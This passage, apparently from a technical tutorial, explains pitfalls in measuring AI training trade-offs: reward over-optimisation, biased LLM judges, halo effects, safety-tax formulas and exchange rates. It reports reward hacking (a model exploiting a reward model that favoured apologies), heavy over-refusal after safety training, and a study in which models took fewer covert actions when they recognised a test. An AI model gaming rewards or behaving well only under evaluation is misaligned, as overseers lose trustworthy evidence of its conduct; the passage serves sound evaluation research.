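When Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added numbers that were not prime, accuracy still fell, from 84 to 51 per cent, but by much less than the first figures suggested. They traced the fall partly to the June version being less likely to reason step by step when asked. Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish what a model can do from what it tends to do. The formatting marks were a change in GPT-4's behaviour and were not evidence about its programming skill, though they still caused a real problem for customers whose software ran its code directly. Before reporting a loss, an evaluator should read some of the failed answers and check that the answer key is balanced.

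### Scores from the training reward

Reinforcement learning pushes a language model towards whatever the reward model scores highly, even when those scores are wrong. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The language model exploited this pattern until the training run collapsed. Evaluating it with the same reward model would have produced inflated scores.

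Researchers call this over-optimisation: the training score keeps rising after real quality has stopped improving or begun to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton gave the standard demonstration in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human ratings would have been expensive, so they let one large reward model, the "gold" model, stand in for human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its ratings and then optimised language models against the smaller ones. One way to optimise is best-of-*n* sampling, in which the language model writes *n* answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. The gain in gold score then closely followed

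$$G(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimised model's answers have moved from the original model's, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The gain peaks at *d* = α/2β and falls to zero at *d* = α/β. The small reward model's score keeps rising throughout, so it cannot be used to tell when the peak has passed.

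Recent training methods have the same problem. Many developers now reward a model for meeting the criteria in a rubric, a written checklist that a judge model applies to each answer. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) followed one such run on medical questions and compared the training score with a separate gold score on a harder set, HealthBench-Hard. Both rose at first, but the gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the training score kept climbing to 72 per cent. In a similar run on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

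Performance does not always rise before it falls. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal reasoning and measured its accuracy on held-out questions early in the run. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the training reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy dropped from 50 to 33 per cent. Over the whole run, accuracy on a larger held-out set fell by 43 points. Meanwhile, the answers became longer, with more citations and legal jargon, which made them look more like a lawyer's work.

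*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses a simple case to explain why an imperfect reward model doesn't have to cause over-optimisation. Suppose a reward model overrates every answer by the same amount *c*, so an answer of true quality *R* scores *R* + *c*. Its scores are all wrong, but it ranks answers perfectly, so choosing the best of *n* by score can't systematically lower true quality. Harm comes from errors that favour particular kinds of answer, because training will produce more of them. We therefore can't predict how much over-optimisation to expect from the size of a reward model's average error.

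The remedy is to score the model with a held-out scorer, one that played no part in its training. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the gap between the training reward model's score and the held-out scorer's as a measure of over-optimisation. The same precaution applies to using reward models to compare whole Pareto fronts, which a later section covers.

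A plain loss can look like a trade-off when some objectives are scored with the training reward and others with independent tests. Suppose a model is trained to be helpful, and its helpfulness rises by 12 points on the training reward while its safety falls by 5 points on a separate test. A developer might accept this as a trade-off. But if helpfulness fell by 1 point when measured with a held-out scorer, the model got worse on both objectives.

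A scorer that was not used in training can still share the errors of the one that was. Two reward models trained on the same human ratings may both have learned that raters like long answers, so their agreement is weak evidence that the scores are right. A scorer trained on different data is safer, and an answer key or fresh human ratings are safer still. If developers use the held-out score to choose which checkpoint to release, they need another one for the final report. Accuracy on ordinary test data does not guarantee that a scorer is reliable either. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes work on reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a score. They beat simpler ones on validation tasks, but the advantage shrank and often reversed once a language model was training against them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment,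 recommends judging the final system with held-out human ratings, adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks.

### Judges that prefer length, position or their own scale

For objectives without an answer key, such as helpfulness or tone, evaluators often have another language model grade the answers. If this judge scores longer answers higher, it will give an advantage to any training method that lengthens answers. Studies from 2023 found a strong length bias, but it may have weakened since. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including models released as late as March 2026, and collected about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, a set of paired answers with human votes, the correlation between the two answers' difference in length and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for every judge.

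That result comes from a single grading prompt, and a correlation near zero doesn't prove that length has no influence. The paired answers also differ in quality, so if the longer ones happened to be worse, a judge could favour length and still show no correlation.

A judge checked against human votes or other benchmark labels can agree with them fairly often for the wrong reasons. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built simple predictors that used only the surface form of two answers, not their meaning. These matched 67.4 per cent of MT-Bench's human votes. In RewardBench, whose designers had tried to control for length, the shorter answer was the correct one in 59.7 per cent of pairs.

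Norman and colleagues found larger effects from the order in which the judge saw the two answers. They showed each pair in both orders and measured how far one position's share of wins departed from 50 per cent. The gap was 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. The two judges with the largest gaps also gave almost identical verdicts when asked again, with a reliability above 0.95, so repeating the test would not have exposed the problem. If the new model's answers always appear in the favoured position, such a judge will show a gain even when the answers are no better. Showing every pair in both orders and averaging the results removes most of the effect.

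Judges also differ in severity, so a change of judge can look like a change in the model. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judge models mark 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. All 12 had similar correlations with human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average marks for the same essays spanned 219 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the essays 133 points lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a developer graded the old model's answers with the earlier judge and the new model's answers with the later one, the new model would seem much worse even if its answers were just as good.

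The same version of the judge should therefore grade both models' answers. Providers withdraw versions, as happened to one of the 12 judges during the study, so a developer may have to grade the old answers again. A developer can detect a change in the judge by regularly grading a fixed set of answers. Sunkavalli calculated that 20 essays were enough to detect four of five version changes at least 86 per cent of the time. The smallest change, of 19 points, required about 100 essays.

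### One impression colouring every score

A score vector is only useful if the scorer measures each objective separately. When a judge grades an answer for accuracy, helpfulness and tone, a good overall impression may raise all three scores. Psychologists have known about this effect in human raters for a century and call it the halo effect. It can make a real conflict between objectives look like a joint gain. Suppose that new training raises helpfulness by 8 points and lowers accuracy by 4, but the friendlier style of the answers adds 6 points to each score. The judge then reports gains of 14 points in helpfulness and 2 in accuracy, which hides the loss of accuracy.

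*Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) found a pattern like this in an early judge, GPT-4o, which graded answers for correctness, completeness, style, conciseness and safety. Factor analysis, which looks for common influences behind a set of scores, showed that correctness, completeness and style all depended heavily on one factor, with loadings of 0.81, 0.84 and 0.81 (1 would mean complete dependence). Safety and conciseness barely depended on it. Spillover would produce this result, but so would a set of answers in which the well-written ones were also correct.

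Sunkavalli tried to separate the two explanations. Each essay had marks on five criteria, and a statistical model accounted for the essay's overall quality and the judge's severity. If the judge marked each criterion on its own merits, the remaining differences in marks should have been mostly unrelated across criteria. But their average correlation was 0.26 across the 12 judges, ranging from 0.15 for the best judge to 0.49 for the worst. Human raters show the effect too. A first comparison suggested that judges were at least as prone to it as people, but when both marked the same essays on the same criteria, no judge was worse than the more affected of the two human raters. Sunkavalli considers the comparison unresolved, and the values changed considerably with the statistical set-up.

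Grading one criterion at a time helps. When Sunkavalli gave six of the cheaper judges a separate request for each criterion, the typical correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and it fell for five of the six. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate judgments as its main measure for the same reason. Separate judgments don't solve the problem entirely, because the judge still reads the whole answer each time and a pleasant style can influence every score.

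*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) proposes comparing two answers directly instead of scoring each out of ten. The judge picks the more accurate answer, then the clearer one, and so on for five criteria. The idea is that a familiar formatting style can easily add a point to every score, but has less influence when the judge compares the content side by side. The method ends with a majority vote across the criteria. Someone looking for trade-offs should leave out this vote because it combines the five results into one.

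### Changing one property at a time

The most direct way to find these errors is to change only one property of an answer and see which scores change. The two versions are otherwise the same, so differences in quality can't explain a change in score the way they could if the answers came from different models.

Chen and colleagues built their test of judges on this idea, using scientific claims that may go further than their evidence. Some edits changed only the wording or layout, and the verdict should have stayed the same. Others changed what the claim said. For example, if a study suggests that a drug may help adults with mild asthma, an edit could widen the claim to all asthma patients or strengthen "may help" to "consistently helps". Human annotators decided which edits changed the correct verdict, so that no model was checking another model's work. Two numbers describe each judge:

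$$\text{invariance} = P(\text{same verdict} \mid \text{harmless edit}), \qquad \text{sensitivity} = P(\text{new verdict} \mid \text{meaningful edit})$$

When compared at a similar level of invariance, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5 per cent of harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9 per cent of meaningful ones. All seven judges were better at detecting when a claim became broader than when it became more certain. A judge with this weakness could overlook a model that had learned to state claims with too much certainty, although the size of the problem may differ for objectives other than overclaiming.

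Judges need to be measured on both invariance and sensitivity. A judge that gives every answer the same verdict has perfect invariance and no sensitivity, while one that changes its verdict after any edit has perfect sensitivity and no invariance. Averaging the two measures would give each judge 50 per cent, even though neither applies the criterion. According to Chen and colleagues, most earlier work on judges measured only invariance.

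An evaluator can also test a judge by keeping the answer the same and changing the criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of the grading criterion for 1,000 health conversations. A judge that follows the criterion should reverse its verdict every time, but Gemma did so in only 16.8 per cent of pairs and LLaMA in 32.2 per cent. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria, and the team checked them by hand only informally, so faulty reversals may explain some of the failures, though probably not most. If a judge ignores the criterion this often, its separate scores for brevity and thoroughness may both measure general quality.

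For a test with several objectives, the edits can cover each one in turn:

| Edit to the answer | Accuracy score | Brevity score | Warmth score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change one fact to make it wrong | Falls | No change | No change |
| Repeat a point in other words | No change | Falls | No change |
| Replace neutral phrases with friendly ones of equal length | No change | No change | Rises |

A good judge would give these results. The cells marked "no change" measure spillover. If friendly phrases raise the accuracy score by 3 points, then a 2-point gain in accuracy from a warmer model is no evidence of improvement and may hide a loss. The cells where the score should change matter as much, because a judge that misses factual errors won't lower the score when accuracy falls, and the unchanged score will then look like proof that nothing was lost.

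Changing only one property of an answer is hard, because a model asked to add jargon may also change the length or correct a mistake. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes a useful procedure. A model rewrites the answer to add a property, such as vagueness, and then rewrites the result to remove it, with an instruction to keep roughly the same length. Comparing the two rewrites is fairer than comparing one of them with the original, because both include any side effects of rewriting. A person should still read a sample to confirm that only the intended property changed.

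### Models that recognise a test

A safety evaluation usually puts the model in an invented situation, and a capable model may detect that it is invented. If the model behaves better when it detects a test, the score will overstate how safe it is in ordinary use.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information from the user. Covert actions became much rarer in tests, but the models' written reasoning often identified the situation as a test, and did so more often after the training than before. The models took fewer covert actions when the researchers altered this reasoning to identify the situation as a test, and more when they altered it to identify the situation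 as real. The researchers therefore could not rule out that awareness of being tested explained part of the improvement.

A made-up example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of cases that it believes to be real and 1 per cent of those it believes to be tests, and that training changes neither rate. If the model recognises 20 per cent of tests before training and 80 per cent afterwards, its measured rate of misbehaviour is

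$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 10 = 8.2\% \text{ before}, \qquad 0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 10 = 2.8\% \text{ after}$$

The rate falls by about two thirds, although the model would behave exactly as before in any situation it classified as real. If the same training also lowered its mathematics score, the developer would report a trade-off between safety and mathematics, even though the model had become worse at mathematics without becoming safer.

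Evaluators can sort the answers by whether the reasoning mentions a test and compare the old and new models within each group. In the example above, that comparison would show no improvement in either group. This check is only partial, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and the situations it recognises as tests may be easier ones in which it would have behaved well anyway. Editing the reasoning, as Apollo Research and OpenAI did, gives better evidence of cause and effect but requires access that outside evaluators rarely have. They can instead make the tests more realistic, for example by building them from records of real use, and see whether the safety gain shrinks.

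## Measuring what a gain cost on other objectives

Even when the scores are sound, there is more than one honest way to report a loss. In one safety-training experiment, the same fall in a model's science test score could be reported as 23 points, 40 per cent or 69 per cent, depending on the formula. The scores come from *Safety Tax* (2025), by Huang, Hu and colleagues, the paper that gave the phenomenon its name.

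### What safety training did to three reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out a long train of thought before it answers. Huang and colleagues tested three such models with 32 billion parameters: s1.1, LIMO and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. All three were built from the same instruction-tuned Qwen model but trained to reason on different data. That training also made them less safe. The Qwen model gave harmful answers to 16.7 per cent of harmful prompts, while s1.1 did so for 60.4 per cent.

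To restore safety, the team fine-tuned each model on 1,000 harmful questions with model answers, going through the set five times and adjusting every weight. They tried two datasets. In DirectRefusal, which they built themselves, each answer has a short, fixed line of thought followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, a long train of thought comes first. They then put 1,000 harmful prompts from BeaverTails to each model, had a moderation model count the harmful answers, and tested reasoning on AIME24 (30 competition problems in mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MATH500 (more mathematics). These are the results for s1.1:

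| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7% |
| s1.1, before safety training | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4% |
| s1.1 with SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8% |
| s1.1 with DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8% |

SafeChain halved the harmful answers and took 7 points off the reasoning average. DirectRefusal removed nearly all of them and took off 31, which left s1.1 worse at reasoning than the Qwen model had been before anyone taught it to reason. (DirectRefusal's questions come from the same collection as the test prompts, so its 0.8 per cent may be flattering.)

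For the other two models, Huang and colleagues report reasoning on GPQA only:

| Model | GPQA: before | SafeChain | DirectRefusal | Harmful answers: before | SafeChain | DirectRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 55.56 | 54.55 | 40.40 | 50.7% | 42.1% | 6.3% |
| LIMO | 49.49 | 41.41 | 34.85 | 29.5% | 30.5% | 1.2% |

LIMO lost 8 points after SafeChain training and became no safer. One of the paper's examples, from s1.1, is similar. When asked what "the f word" is in Spanish, the original model reasoned its way to the right word. After SafeChain training, it still offered vulgar words but missed the right one.

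Huang and colleagues tested only two datasets and one training method, which is too little to establish their conclusion that there "seems to be an unavoidable trade-off" between reasoning and safety in this kind of training pipeline. They also had no control model trained on harmless questions with equally short answers, so some of DirectRefusal's damage may come from teaching a reasoning model to stop thinking early. They measured reasoning accuracy and harmful answers, but not over-refusal.

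### Three ways to express a loss

Write *B* for the baseline's score, *N* for the new model's score and *c* for the score that guessing would earn. Then

$$\text{raw loss} = B - N, \qquad \text{relative loss} = \frac{B-N}{B}, \qquad \text{loss above chance} = \frac{B-N}{B-c}$$

Applied to s1.1 after DirectRefusal, each formula picks out a different test as the worst hit:

| Test | Before → after | Raw loss | Relative loss | Loss above chance |
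|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 40.00 → 13.33 | 26.7 points | **67%** | 67% |
| GPQA | 58.59 → 35.35 | 23.2 points | 40% | **69%** |
| MATH500 | 91.60 → 48.80 | **42.8 points** | 47% | 47% |

GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing scores about 25 per cent. The two mathematics tests ask for a written answer, which is almost impossible to guess, so the last two columns are the same for those tests.

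The raw loss is the easiest measure to check, but it doesn't show the model's starting score. A fall from 30 to 20 and a fall from 95 to 85 are both losses of 10 points, but the first model has lost a third of its right answers and the second about a tenth. The raw loss also doesn't show how many questions the test has. The 26.7 points that s1.1 lost on AIME24 are eight problems out of 30.

Relative loss fixes the first of these faults but creates another by magnifying any change in a score that started very low. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* ranks training methods by their average relative change over ten tests of safety and general ability. On Llama-3.1-8B, the paper's own method has an average gain of 31.5 per cent, against 20.2 for plain fine-tuning. The whole lead comes from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions on which the original model scored 1.90 per cent. The paper's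 method raised this score to 2.88 and plain fine-tuning lowered it to 0.72, which are relative changes of +52 and −62 per cent. Without SimpleQA, the two methods tie at 29.3. On Qwen2.5-7B, removing SimpleQA reverses the order, and plain fine-tuning leads by 46.2 to 42.5. SimpleQA has little effect on the average of raw changes, in which the paper's method leads by about 1 point on Llama and 0.3 on Qwen. The paper does advise readers to look at the individual scores before the average.

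Loss above chance, which the previous section used for grammar tests, is unreliable when the baseline is close to chance. The original Llama in the same paper scored 22.90 on GPQA, slightly worse than guessing, and plain fine-tuning raised this to 24.58. Because the baseline is below chance, the formula's denominator is negative, and the small improvement comes out as a loss of 80 per cent. An evaluator should leave such a test out of the calculation and report that the original model could not do it.

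Some papers also count a negative tax as zero. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the safety tax as the raw loss in reasoning, or zero if reasoning improves. This is harmless for a single score. But if an evaluator applied it to each test and then averaged, a model that went up 2 points on one test and down 2 on another would show a tax of 1 point. With enough noisy tests, even an unchanged model would almost certainly show a tax.

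### Exchange rates

None of these formulas mentions what the model gained. The exchange rate does:

$$\text{exchange rate} = \frac{\text{points lost on one objective}}{\text{points gained on another}}$$

The first section used two rows from *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, in which a dial controls how strongly alignment affects Llama-3.1-8B. Strength 0 is the instruction-tuned model, strength 1 is the model after preference training with DPO, and higher strengths push the same change further than the training did. The paper tested Qwen2.5-7B as well, and at five strengths:

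| Strength | Llama: TruthfulQA | Llama: GSM8K | Qwen: TruthfulQA | Qwen: GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.29 | 57.01 | 56.37 | 82.22 |
| 0.5 | 54.83 | 60.05 | 57.26 | 77.75 |
| 1 | 56.90 | 60.65 | 58.44 | 72.71 |
| 1.5 | 59.98 | 57.92 | 59.59 | 68.99 |
| 2 | 61.07 | 54.74 | 61.05 | 65.50 |

Between strength 0 and strength 2, Qwen gains 4.7 points on truthfulness and loses 16.7 on arithmetic, or 3.6 points lost for each point gained. Llama gains 6.8 and loses 2.3, or 0.3 points lost for each point gained. For the same gain in truthfulness, Qwen appears to lose more than ten times as many arithmetic points as Llama.

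In the intermediate rows, however, Llama's arithmetic improves at first. A developer who stopped at strength 1.5 would get 5.7 of the 6.8 points of truthfulness, with arithmetic still 0.9 points above where it started. The entire loss comes in the last step, where Llama loses 2.9 points of arithmetic for each point of truthfulness gained. Qwen's rate falls steadily from 5.0 in the first step to 2.4 in the last, which reverses the ranking of the two models in that last step.

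Two endpoints therefore give only the average rate between them. Someone deciding whether to go further needs the rate for the next step, which is also the least reliable because it divides one small difference by another. If Llama's truthfulness had risen by half a point more in the last step, its rate would have been 2.0, and Qwen's rate would again have been the higher of the two.

Negative exchange rates are misleading without the scores beside them, because the rate is negative both when the two objectives improve and when they both get worse. Llama's first step has a rate of −5.6 because both scores rose. LIMO's training on SafeChain has a rate of −8.1 because reasoning fell and harmful answers went up slightly.

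There is also no reason to treat a point on GSM8K, which means solving 1 per cent more of a particular set of school problems, as equal to a point on TruthfulQA. Changing the problems in a test can change the number of points lost per point gained, even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model loses 10 points on a test of 100 hard problems. Adding 100 problems so easy that the model always solves them would reduce the loss to 5 points and halve the points lost per point gained. Comparing Llama with Qwen on the same two tests avoids some of this problem, but not all of it, because they started 25 points apart on GSM8K.

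### Comparing methods at equal safety

Training s1.1 on DirectRefusal lowered its GPQA score by 0.39 points for each percentage point of harmful answers removed, compared with 0.24 for SafeChain. The difference may arise because DirectRefusal removed nearly all the harmful answers, and removing the last few may lower the score most. SafeChain might have lowered it just as much if Huang and colleagues had trained for longer and brought harmful answers as close to zero.

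*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* has a clear example of a method that seems to do less damage to other abilities because it improves safety less. The paper fine-tunes Qwen2.5-7B for safety and compares two ways of limiting the damage. Merging averages the fine-tuned weights with the original ones. Projection, the paper's own method, removes from each safety update the part that would interfere with performance on a small set of general questions. StrongREJECT measures the safety gain using harmful requests. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and AdvGLUE tests language understanding on sentences altered to cause errors.

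| Method | Safety gain | IFEval loss | Lost per point gained | AdvGLUE loss | Lost per point gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 45.7 | 7.0 | 0.15 | 8.1 | 0.18 |
| Merging | 21.8 | 2.6 | 0.12 | 3.7 | 0.17 |
| Projection | 42.5 | 1.3 | 0.03 | 7.8 | 0.18 |

Merging cuts both losses by more than half, but it also cuts the safety gain by more than half, so the losses per unit of safety gained hardly change. Doing less safety training could achieve most of the same reduction in losses. Projection is a real improvement because it keeps nearly all the safety gain and most of the instruction following, but it prevents almost none of the loss on AdvGLUE.

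A matched comparison removes the ambiguity. The evaluator runs each method at several strengths, for example with more or less safety data, and compares reasoning scores at the same safety score. Suppose method A scores 70 on reasoning when its safety score is 80, and 58 when its safety score is 95, while method B scores 60 on reasoning with a safety score of 90. If A's developers published only their safest setting, A would appear 2 points worse than B at reasoning. A straight line between A's two settings gives a reasoning score of 62 at a safety score of 90, so at equal safety A is 2 points better. Assuming a straight line can be inaccurate, as Llama's arithmetic showed, so it is best to have settings close to the point of comparison.

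The safety score used for matching must also distinguish between models that behave differently, which it may not do near the top of its scale. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1 separately on two other safety datasets, STAR-1 and R1-ACT. Both resulting models averaged 98.4 per cent over three safety tests, but on BeaverTails the STAR-1 model gave harmful answers to 17 per cent of prompts and the R1-ACT model to 40 per cent. On XSTest's harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the STAR-1 model avoided over-refusal 49 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for the R1-ACT model.

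### How much of the cost belongs to safety

Xie and colleagues suspected that the safety tax comes from training a model on text in a foreign style. The answers in a safety dataset usually come from some other model, so training on them teaches the target model that style as well as how to refuse. To test this, they had s1.1-7B reword the reasoning and answers in its own style before training it on them. They kept the original text when a rewording ran past 5,000 tokens or commented on the task instead of doing it. Everything else about the training stayed the same. The reasoning score below is the average of GPQA, MATH500, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU.

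| Training data | Reasoning | Safety, three tests | Harmful answers, BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (s1.1-7B) | 57.8 | 38.3 | 55.1% |
| R1-ACT, original | 21.1 | 98.4 | 40.0% |
| R1-ACT, reworded | 42.3 | 98.4 | 39.9% |
| STAR-1, original | 40.7 | 98.4 | 17.1% |
| STAR-1, reworded | 44.1 | 98.1 | 4.8% |
| DirectRefusal, original | 18.5 | 99.5 | 1.2% |
| DirectRefusal, reworded | 48.7 | 96.3 | 1.9% |

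The R1-ACT rows are a closely matched comparison, because safety was the same on all the tests. The original data lowered reasoning by 36.7 points and the reworded data by 15.5, so nearly 60 per cent of the loss came from whose words the model was learning. With STAR-1, rewording recovered only 3.4 of the 17.1 points lost, though it made the model safer on BeaverTails. Rewording recovered the most reasoning with DirectRefusal, 30 points, but that result is the hardest to interpret. The reworded version scored 91.2 on WildJailbreak, one of the three safety tests, compared with 98.8 for the original, so some of the recovery may reflect weaker safety training.

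The averages are a little suspect because answers had a limit of 5,000 tokens, which a reasoning model can easily exceed. Before any safety training, s1.1-7B scored 28.7 on MMLU-Pro, half the 57.4 of the ordinary Qwen model with which Xie and colleagues compared it. If many of its answers were cut off, the reasoning score partly measures how long its reasoning runs.

Becoming safe may not account for the remaining 10 to 15 points either. Xie and colleagues repeated the DirectRefusal training with a low-rank method similar to the LoRA training that Xue and Mirzasoleiman used. With reworded data, the model scored 98.7 on safety and 59.2 on reasoning, slightly above its starting reasoning score. If this result holds, s1.1-7B did not have to lose reasoning ability on these tests to become safe. But the companion run gives reason to check the result before relying on it. With the original data,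 the same low-rank training left all three safety scores unchanged to the decimal, which suggests that the training had barely changed the model.

*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* traces a different loss, in answers to follow-up questions, to preference data that contained only single questions. As the strength of alignment rose from 0 to 2, Qwen2.5-7B got better at the first question in a conversation (7.43 to 8.51 on MT-Bench, where a judge model scores the answers) and worse at the follow-up (7.01 to 5.58). In one case the model solved a puzzle about coloured cars in a company car park, but when asked next to list the car colours from last to first, it ranked fashionable car colours. It answered correctly when the follow-up began with "According to the above passage", so it could still use the context but no longer did so without a prompt. When the researchers first trained the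 model further on longer conversations and then aligned it, the follow-up score fell only from 7.20 to 7.06.

A method can eliminate the loss on the objective its designers measure and still leave a large loss elsewhere. Sun and colleagues train on safety and reasoning problems together and subtract the conflicting part of any safety update that would make reasoning worse, which they describe as "effectively eliminating the safety tax". On a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, average safety rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while the average of five general tests barely fell, from 65.5 to 64.8. But one of the five, the programming test LiveCodeBench, fell from 39.8 to 33.7. In an ablation that switched off one component at a time, removing the subtraction lowered safety slightly to moderately, MATH500 by 2.5 points and LiveCodeBench by 1.2 points. The subtraction helps, but much of the good result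 must come from the other components.

The larger side effect is over-refusal. The original DeepSeek model refused 4.7 per cent of harmless requests on average over three tests, while the version whose safety scores match the headline results refused 47.7 per cent. Sun and colleagues also trained a version with harmless requests added to the training data. Its refusal rate fell to 22.3 per cent, and its average safety on two tests fell from 99.0 to 96.1. That is a much better compromise, but the refusal rate is still nearly five times the original. Xie and colleagues found a similar effect in s1.1-7B, which refused none of XSTest's harmless prompts before training on DirectRefusal and about half of them afterwards.

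### Equal distance from the starting model

If unfamiliar data does damage by pulling a model away from its old habits, then it makes sense to compare methods that have pulled equally far. The usual measure of distance is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton used to track over-optimisation. For a prompt *x* and answers *y*, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{new}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{old}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{new}}}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

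where π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that a model gives to an answer. To estimate it, the evaluator lets the new model write answers to a set of prompts, looks up the log-probability that each model assigns to every answer, and averages the difference. Two identical models have a divergence of zero. If the old model says "yes" and "no" equally often and the new one says "yes" 90 per cent of the time, the divergence is

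$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37$$

Swapping the two models gives 0.51, so a report should state the direction.

Comparing two methods at equal KL helps explain why one causes a larger loss. Suppose one method lowers a model's mathematics score by 3 points and another lowers it by 9, each at the settings its inventors chose. If both lower it by about 5 when they have moved the model equally far, the second method's larger loss came mostly from harder training. If the gap remains, the second method moves the model in a more damaging direction. Giving both methods the same penalty β on drift doesn't ensure equal KL, because a stronger reward will push the model further against the same penalty.

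A successful safety method should have a large divergence on harmful prompts, where it is meant to replace the old answers, and almost none on mathematics problems. A single average over both would penalise a method for changes it was meant to make, so it is more useful to match methods on the harmful prompts and then compare how far each has drifted on the mathematics problems.

A small divergence on the mathematics problems also limits how far accuracy on them can have fallen. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event can change by at most the square root of half the divergence, so with a divergence of 0.02, accuracy can't have changed by more than 10 percentage points. This limit is rarely useful for reasoning models, because small divergences at each word add up to a large total over a long answer.

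Xie and colleagues measured distance differently, by comparing the text of the trained model's answers on MATH500 with the original model's. When they kept the number of safety examples fixed at 600 and raised the reworded share from none to all, the answers became more similar to the original ones by most of their measures, and accuracy rose from 29.0 to 66.4 per cent. This fits their explanation, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that has lost the ability to solve a problem will write a different answer from one that can solve it. Similarity between mathematics answers therefore partly measures mathematical ability, as would KL divergence on the same problems.

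### Dividing scores by model width

*Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) makes the more radical claim that the tax is a "projection artifact", which appears only when one ignores how wide the models are. Amin compared models of different sizes within a family, measuring reasoning with HellaSwag and truthfulness with TruthfulQA. In Pythia, a family of eight models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the correlation between the two scores was −0.989, so the models that reasoned better were less truthful. Amin then divided both scores by the model's width, the length of the list of numbers with which it represents each word, and the correlation became +0.963. It also turned positive in the four other families Amin tested, for example from −0.981 to +0.995 in BLOOM.

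Division can produce this reversal by itself. Here are four imaginary models whose scores move in exactly opposite directions:

| Width | Reasoning | Truthfulness | Reasoning ÷ width | Truthfulness ÷ width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 45 | 30.0 | 45.0 |
| 2 | 40 | 42 | 20.0 | 21.0 |
| 4 | 50 | 39 | 12.5 | 9.8 |
| 8 | 60 | 36 | 7.5 | 4.5 |

The division changes the correlation from −1.00 to +0.99, although the models are the same. From the first row to the last, the scores at most double while the width grows eightfold, so the divided scores mostly reflect how narrow each model is. If all four models had a truthfulness score of 40, the correlation after division would still be +0.99, even though truthfulness would then be unrelated to reasoning.

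Amin acknowledges that a shared, growing denominator can create a positive correlation, and cites a measurement inside the models that involves no ratios as independent support. The reversal itself should not count as evidence. To test whether width matters, one could compare models with the same number of parameters but different widths, or fit a statistical model that predicts truthfulness from reasoning and width as separate variables.

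The word "tax" also means something different in Amin's paper, which compares larger and smaller models that have had only pretraining. One of its measures is the change in TruthfulQA divided by the change in HellaSwag between neighbouring sizes, a kind of exchange rate. Between OLMo's 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions, HellaSwag rises by 13.9 points and TruthfulQA stays at 31.1, so the rate is zero. A developer can't use this number to learn what safety training did to a 7-billion-parameter model, because neither model had any.

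## Counting the answers that got worse

An average score can rise while a model loses correct answers that its users relied on. Suppose an old model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right and its replacement gets 820. The new model may have kept all 800 and added 20, or it may have lost 180 of them and gained 200. The average is the same in both cases, so an evaluator has to save both models' answers and compare them question by question to find out which happened.

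### Four outcomes for each question

Suppose the comparison comes out like this:

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 740 (kept) | 60 (lost) | 800 |
| Old model wrong | 80 (gained) | 120 (never had) | 200 |
| Total | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

The average shows only the difference of 20 between answers gained and answers lost. Researchers call each lost answer a negative flip. The next section covers whether luck could explain the difference.

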